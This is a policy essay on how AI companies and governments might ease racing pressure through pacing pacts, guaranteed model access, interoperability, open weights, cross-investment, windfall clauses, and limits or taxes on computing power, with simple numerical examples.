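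FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible if the exemption is a stopgap until Congress acts. But if Congress imposed the limits itself, the companies would hardly need an exemption, and a company that still asked for a broad one would deserve his suspicion.

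David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, made a simpler objection: companies that want to slow down can do so without waiting for the government. He is right about the law, because a company that slows down alone has made no agreement with its rivals. Anthropic answered in mid-2026 that pausing alone would only change which company was in front. That is a good reason not to stop for a year, but a much weaker one for avoiding smaller steps, and Anthropic was taking some by November.

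### What slowed down

Amodei announced four steps in his second essay and called them experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. Finally, it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Parekh's summary of the essay includes all four steps.

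The 14-day wait is probably too short to matter much. In an invented example, a company trains a better model every 90 days, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. A 14-day wait would reduce the research done in one cycle by about 5 per cent. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would reduce it by 22 to 33 per cent. Anthropic has therefore accepted a small part of the slowdown it wants for everyone, which is consistent with it still worrying about its rivals.

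The six-week delay is more substantial. Amodei noted that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up half of a lead. But Anthropic can still experiment and improve its existing models in the meantime. The delay also gives it time to protect the new model from theft, which it might have wanted anyway. The transfer of staff may be the best evidence of restraint, because it includes several of the company's most senior capability researchers, whom any competitor would like to hire.

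Investors did not seem to regard the steps as a serious sacrifice. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced them. The company had already completed its share sale.

Other developers kept releasing models during the autumn. Their capital spending plans hardly changed, but this is only weak evidence against the endorsements. Much of the construction was already under way, and companies could use the extra capacity to serve customers instead of training stronger models.

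OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is more direct evidence about training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figure shows how much a limit would have to slow training, but not whether OpenAI slowed down after Amodei's proposal, because most of the 2026 period came before it.

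If OpenAI and Google have not slowed down by January, Anthropic will face a harder choice. It can extend the delay and risk its position, or start training and confirm that it will wait only briefly for its rivals.

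## Measures for those who fear being left out

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down, each would have less reason to fear the other. A software company that worries about being left out would be much less reassured, because a start-up, a foreign laboratory or a developer of open-weight models could still change its industry. Suppose, as before, that five developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of bringing about such a change. If two of them stopped altogether, the chance that at least one developer succeeds would fall only from 97 to 88 per cent. A pacing agreement would only slow those two down, so the chance would fall by even less.

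The agreement would help the company a little if it slowed the rise in customers' expectations, because the company could then stay in the market for less money. Developers outside the agreement could undo this by continuing at full speed. To reassure the company, somebody would have to make staying out of the market less harmful to it, or slow the shift for everyone, including developers that don't exist yet.

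### What a guarantee changes

Suppose a law guarantees the invented software company access to the best models, on terms that raise the value of staying out from 100 to 300.

| | Leading | Following | Staying out | Ranking stake | Participation stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No measure** | 500 | 350 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| **Guaranteed access** | 500 | 350 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| **Pact that fixes the ranking** | 500 | 350 | 100 | 0 in practice | 250 |

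Under the pact, the company would still prefer to be first, but no amount of spending could get it there, so its stake in the ranking would no longer affect its budget.

These figures leave out what the company spends. With its best budget of 80, the company gains 380 on average from taking part, or 300 after subtracting that budget. Guaranteed access is also worth 300, so a guarantee that removes four fifths of the participation stake is just enough to make the company willing to stop.

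The company also has to believe the guarantee. If it sees an 80 per cent chance that the supplier will honour it, staying out is worth only 260 on average, and the company keeps building. Even if the guarantee offered access as good as a follower's place, worth 350, the company would need to see at least an 80 per cent chance that the supplier would honour it.

The arithmetic also leaves out the fees that a company would pay the leader if it stopped training models and rented the leader's instead. Those fees would help fund the leader's research. The leader would have one fewer competitor and more to spend, so the race as a whole might not slow down.

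### Access on fair terms

A guarantee of access could require large developers to sell access to their best models to anyone, including competitors, on published terms. Without one, a supplier can suddenly cut off a software company that depends on its model, which is what such companies fear. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. This was a reasonable business decision, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

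Governments have forced a dominant company to share its technology before. In 1956 AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone network, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) recounts that the settlement opened more than 7,800 patents to other companies and kept AT&T out of industries other than telecommunications. Economists found that it increased follow-on innovation in those industries by 15 per cent. Martin Watzinger and co-authors found no such effect within telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut competitors out. The patents apparently helped most where AT&T was barred from competing with the companies using them.

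Access to AI would be harder to enforce than a patent licence. A company with a licence can use the invention without further help, but a company that rents a model needs the supplier to keep running it. The supplier could also drive customers out of business while obeying the rule. If it charges them 8 for each task and sells its own finished product for 9, a customer with other costs of 2 loses money by matching that price. The supplier might also serve outsiders last when chips are short. Corrigan identifies computing power, data, models and product distribution as four chokepoints in the industry, so a company with guaranteed access to models could still be blocked at one of the others.

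A guarantee that covered only models on sale would give developers a reason to keep their best ones for internal research. Zuckerberg's essay for Meta calls this the most dangerous scenario, because other systems could not check a model that was kept hidden. Regulators could require developers to sell a model within some period of using it themselves. But a strict deadline might lead developers to release models that need more safety testing.

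Corrigan favours more competition because he wants faster American innovation, so he would be unlikely to recommend his measures as a way to slow the race. He also cites evidence that competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it, because lower profits leave companies less to invest. Access rules could therefore reduce the fear of being left out without slowing AI progress.

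### Letting customers switch

Interoperability rules require different companies' products to work together and often let customers take their data with them when they leave. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch. AI developers have also adopted some common standards voluntarily. For example, OpenAI supports the Model Context Protocol, a method Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data.

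If customers can switch easily, a company that enters late can still win them. In the unequal-loss calculation, the cutoff for building early was a 17 per cent chance of a shift. It rose to 33 per cent when late entry could recover 60 per cent of the loss. Interoperability makes switching easier, so it could let a company wait for better evidence before building.

But easy switching also makes a small lead worth more, since customers can move to the best model as soon as it appears. Zuckerberg bases his claim that a two-month lead is so valuable on the idea that people always want the most advanced model. A rule that reassures latecomers by making switching easy might therefore make the leaders race harder against each other.

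It may also be difficult to move the most important thing, which is what an assistant has learned about a customer. The assistant could export its notes from years of work, but a different model might make poor use of them. If the developer has instead trained the model on the customer's work, there may be nothing to export.

### Open weights as insurance

A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running the model, without relying on anyone's promises, even if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or becomes a competitor. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models that can run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta also said it would publish a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2, and Axios described the two as the largest American open models.

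The value of this insurance depends on the quality of the open model. If an open model is adequate for the software company's products, staying out might be worth 250, and the participation stake would fall to 100. If customers insist on the most capable models, staying out might be worth little more than before. A downloaded model also becomes outdated, so the company depends on someone publishing the next one, and Meta has stopped publishing its models before.

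Open weights also make entry cheaper. If the company could enter for 30 instead of 60 by building on an open model, following would be worth 320 after costs, more than the 250 from staying out. It would still take part, though with less to lose and a smaller budget. Other companies could enter cheaply too, which might bring the shift sooner. And if an open model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't recall the copies.

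Open models could either increase or ease the pressure on leading developers. Dylan Patel argued that they push the leaders to release their best work sooner, while Altman once hoped that publishing a small model would discourage others from starting. Open weights also do little for a government that wants its own people to know how to build models. South Korea, for example, rejected Naver's use of Qwen.

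### Owning part of another laboratory

A company can also buy shares in a developer that might beat it. Suppose the software company has already paid for a tenth of whichever developer ends up leading. If a rival leads, those shares add 50 to the company's value whether it follows or stays out, so following is worth 400 and staying out 150. The ranking stake falls from 150 to 100, but the participation stake is still 250.

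This result complicates the view that such investments insure against irrelevance. The shares reduce the harm of being absent, which matters to a company that might otherwise fail, but they don't make absence more attractive relative to following. For that, the investor needs rights it can use instead of building its own models.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it and had rights to its models and products until 2032. The companies' earlier contract had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. The new one lifted that ban, and the next month Microsoft announced a team to work on superintelligence. This suggests that the contract had held Microsoft back more than its shares had. Nadella's worry about Microsoft becoming the next IBM also shows that an investor can secure access to a technology and then start to fear depending on it.

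Google owns part of Anthropic but still builds its own frontier model, Gemini. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion more of Anthropic's stock when Anthropic went public in November 2026. That is about a fifth of Alphabet's capital spending in the previous quarter. The purchase cut the further financing Anthropic could request from Google, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion.

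Alphabet and Amazon, which both own stakes in Anthropic, planned large increases in capital spending for 2026. Some of that spending serves Anthropic as a customer, so it doesn't prove that the two companies are racing as hard as ever. Google's work on Gemini is better evidence that Google is still racing. Nobody knows whether Google would have spent more on Gemini without a stake in Anthropic, but there is no sign that the stake made Google stop trying to lead.

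Buying shares can also speed up the developer that sells them. Anthropic can spend Google's $10 billion on computing power, so the investment that protects Google if Anthropic succeeds also makes that success more likely. Broadcom is in a similar position on a smaller scale. According to Zinner, it supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

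### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause*, by the Oxford researchers O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), proposed that AI companies promise, before anyone has won the race, to give away much of any extraordinary profit. The main payments would begin when a company's annual profits reached about 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which is now more than $1 trillion and several times what any company has ever earned in a year. Because such profits are unlikely, the expected cost of the promise is low. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American directors could therefore legally sign it, and that a company could gain goodwill from its staff, customers and governments.

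Bova and colleagues added the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which companies cut safety to win. Suppose every company pledges a share *t* of the prize and values a donated dollar at 1 − *d* times a dollar it keeps. The donated part is worth the same to a company whoever wins, so the companies compete only for the rest. This reduces effective enmity, which measures how much worse it is to lose than to win, to (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*) of its original value.

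In the earlier example, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 accepted a 70 per cent chance of disaster when enmity was at its maximum. If *t* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625 and the risk falls to 52 per cent. The leader gives away half the prize, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.30 to 0.38 because disaster is less likely. With a pledge of about 80 per cent, the risk falls to zero and the leader's payoff rises to 0.68. Bova and colleagues found that companies usually gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous.

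To protect those who sign, the clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed. But a single holdout could then block it, and a new company that hadn't signed might appear after it took effect. Investors might prefer to fund that company, since it could keep everything it earned.

Bova and colleagues call the clause credible because companies rarely want to leave it as they learn who is ahead. But they concede that the eventual winner might break its promise, and might even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A promise can also change well before then, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI originally limited what investors could earn and assigned any remaining value to its non-profit parent. The Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that the size of the cap was not transparent and that OpenAI proposed replacing this structure in December 2024. When the change took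 effect the next year, the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company in place of its claim on everything above the cap. That stake is valuable, but the old claim would have been worth far more in the extreme case the cap was designed for.

### How much a winner would have to share

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race between two developers that choose when to deploy AGI as its value, V, grows. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both developers lose D. The second developer receives a share S of the prize. Each would rather deploy first once

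V > I/(π(1 − 2S)).

D doesn't appear in the formula because both developers suffer the disaster, whoever causes it. For example, let I be 10, π be 0.8 and D be 100. If the winner takes everything, the developers deploy when the prize reaches 12.5. Counting the harm to both, they should wait until it reaches 62.5. Guaranteeing the second developer 20 per cent of the prize raises the point at which they deploy to only about 21. A 40 per cent share would make them wait until 62.5, and the required share approaches half as the possible disaster gets worse.

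Tan presents the windfall clause as a way to reduce the "fear of missing out" by guaranteeing losing companies a share of the gains. But O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving the money to good causes, so a losing company would gain nothing unless it cared about those causes. Tan's model also has only two developers, so coming second is the same as missing out.

With three outcomes, the clause mainly reduces the ranking stake. If the winner in the software example gave 60 of its 500 to charity, the ranking stake would fall from 150 to 90, but the participation stake would remain 250. Paying the same amount to every company that didn't win, including those that stayed out, wouldn't change the participation stake either. Only a payment reserved for companies that stayed out would reduce it, but almost any company could claim that it had been about to build a frontier model.

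### Funds and taxes on profits

The closest thing to a windfall clause in 2026 is a fund that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and lets the board add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in value above a set baseline. Shares committed now are more credible than a promise about future profits. However, Anthropic owns the fund itself, the additions are optional and competitors have promised nothing in return.

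OpenAI has suggested giving the US government a 5 per cent stake and having other American AI companies do the same, according to The Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5pc stake FT reports*. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan is modelled on Alaska's fund, which pays residents dividends from oil revenue, and that it might need an act of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, which would go into a national fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026).

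These plans would spread the gains from AI but give companies little reason to slow down. A fund that owns half the shares also bears half the costs, so managers who want to maximise the company's total value would make the same investments as before. The money would also go to citizens, and a company that fears irrelevance would still have no place in its industry if it fell behind.

### Sharing between countries

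A national fund also leaves other countries out. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxes mainly benefit people in the country that collects them, and that AI could remove the advantage poorer countries get from cheap labour. A windfall clause could send money abroad. But a government that fears dependence wants a secure supply of the technology, and money doesn't help if nobody will sell it.

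Nuclear power offers a precedent for reassuring countries that fear being left out of AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply through no fault of their own. A similar reserve for AI could hold computing capacity and copies of good models in several neutral countries, and release them under rules agreed beforehand. Unlike reactor fuel, which keeps for years, a stored model could be out of date within months.

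Sharing can also help a country build what it promised not to build. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Peaceful and military uses are even harder to separate with AI, because a model that writes good software can also help attack other people's software. A leading country would therefore want to share finished services that it can monitor and cut off, but the recipient would want something that nobody can cut off.

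### Limits and taxes that bind entrants too

Governments could instead slow the shift itself by limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. A company would then have less reason to fear a sudden move by an unknown competitor. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could track many of the chips from the factory. They could also bar foreign developers from selling models trained above the limit.

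Governments would have to tighten a limit on computing power as methods improved. If better methods doubled what a chip could do each year, governments would have to halve the limit each year to hold effective computing power steady. The limit also wouldn't stop customers from finding new uses for existing models. A search company could lose its users to today's chatbots even if nobody trained a better one.

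A tax on computing power works differently, because how much a company needs depends on how much others buy. Suppose a tax doubles the price and every developer buys half as much. If customers' expectations fall to match, the software company can keep its place for the same 60 as before, and AI advances more slowly. If foreign developers escape the tax and expectations don't fall, the company has to pay 120. It would still pay, because following is worth 250 more than staying out. It would give up only if the price more than quadrupled, and by then the tax's main effect would be to shift the market to foreign developers.

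Tan suggests a deposit that a developer loses if it deploys AGI without independent safety certification. In the numerical example, a deposit of 100 would raise the value at which the first developer deploys from 12.5 to 37.5, and a deposit of 200 would raise it to the desired 62.5. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global disaster. Large deposits would also keep out small companies, which are often the most afraid of being left out.

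### When insurance encourages risk

Guaranteed access can make a company more willing to gamble. Suppose the software company is behind and could rush out an untested product, with a 30 per cent chance of becoming the leader and a 70 per cent chance of ruining its position. Without guaranteed access, the gamble is worth 220 on average, so the company prefers the safe 350 it gets by staying a follower. If guaranteed access makes failure worth 300 instead of 100, the gamble is worth 360, and the company takes it.

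A regulator could withdraw access from companies that break safety rules. If the regulator were sure to catch them, this would bring the value of the gamble back down to 220. But every condition gives the supplier or the regulator a possible excuse to cut a company off, which makes the guarantee less reassuring to companies that behave well.

### When companies want control

These payments and guarantees suit companies that mainly want income or a secure business. But OpenAI's founders wanted a say in how AI developed, and Zuckerberg writes that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Shares in another company don't necessarily give the owner a say in what it does. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat.

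In Tan's model, concern about safety can make developers race even when they would share the prize generously. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its competitor's only 70 per cent. With the same costs as before and the prize split equally, it would still rather deploy first, however small the prize, because a competitor's disaster would hurt it too. Both developers can hold such beliefs about each other, in which case each would rather deploy first.

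Such a company might instead accept a share in decisions, such as a vote on when anyone may deploy a new model. Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releases, and he thinks an industry-wide version would help. If outsiders had real votes in such a body, a company could influence AI without leading the race. But it would have to trust the leader to obey when outvoted, and a windfall clause is hard to believe for the same reason.

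The table compares the measures by their probable effect on each fear.

| Measure | Fear of a rival | Fear of irrelevance | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pact between leaders** | Weakens it | Changes little | Outsiders continue at full speed |
| **Guaranteed access** | Changes little | Weakens it if companies trust the guarantee | Suppliers favour their own products |
| **Interoperability** | May strengthen it | Weakens it by making late entry easier | What an assistant has learned doesn't transfer |
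| **Open weights** | Could go either way | Weakens it while open models stay near the frontier | Developers stop publishing, or the shift comes sooner |
| **Stakes in other laboratories** | Weaken it if they are large | Change little without rights to use the models | The money speeds up the race |
| **Windfall clause** | Weakens it | Changes little | A competitor refuses to sign, or the winner doesn't pay |
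| **Sharing between countries** | Changes little | Weakens it if supply is secure | The supplier cuts off access in a crisis |
| **Limits on everyone's computing** | Weaken it | Weaken it, though existing models still spread | Methods improve, or a major country refuses |
| **Taxes on everyone's computing** | Slow the race without removing the fear | Slow the shift without removing the fear | Untaxed developers take over |
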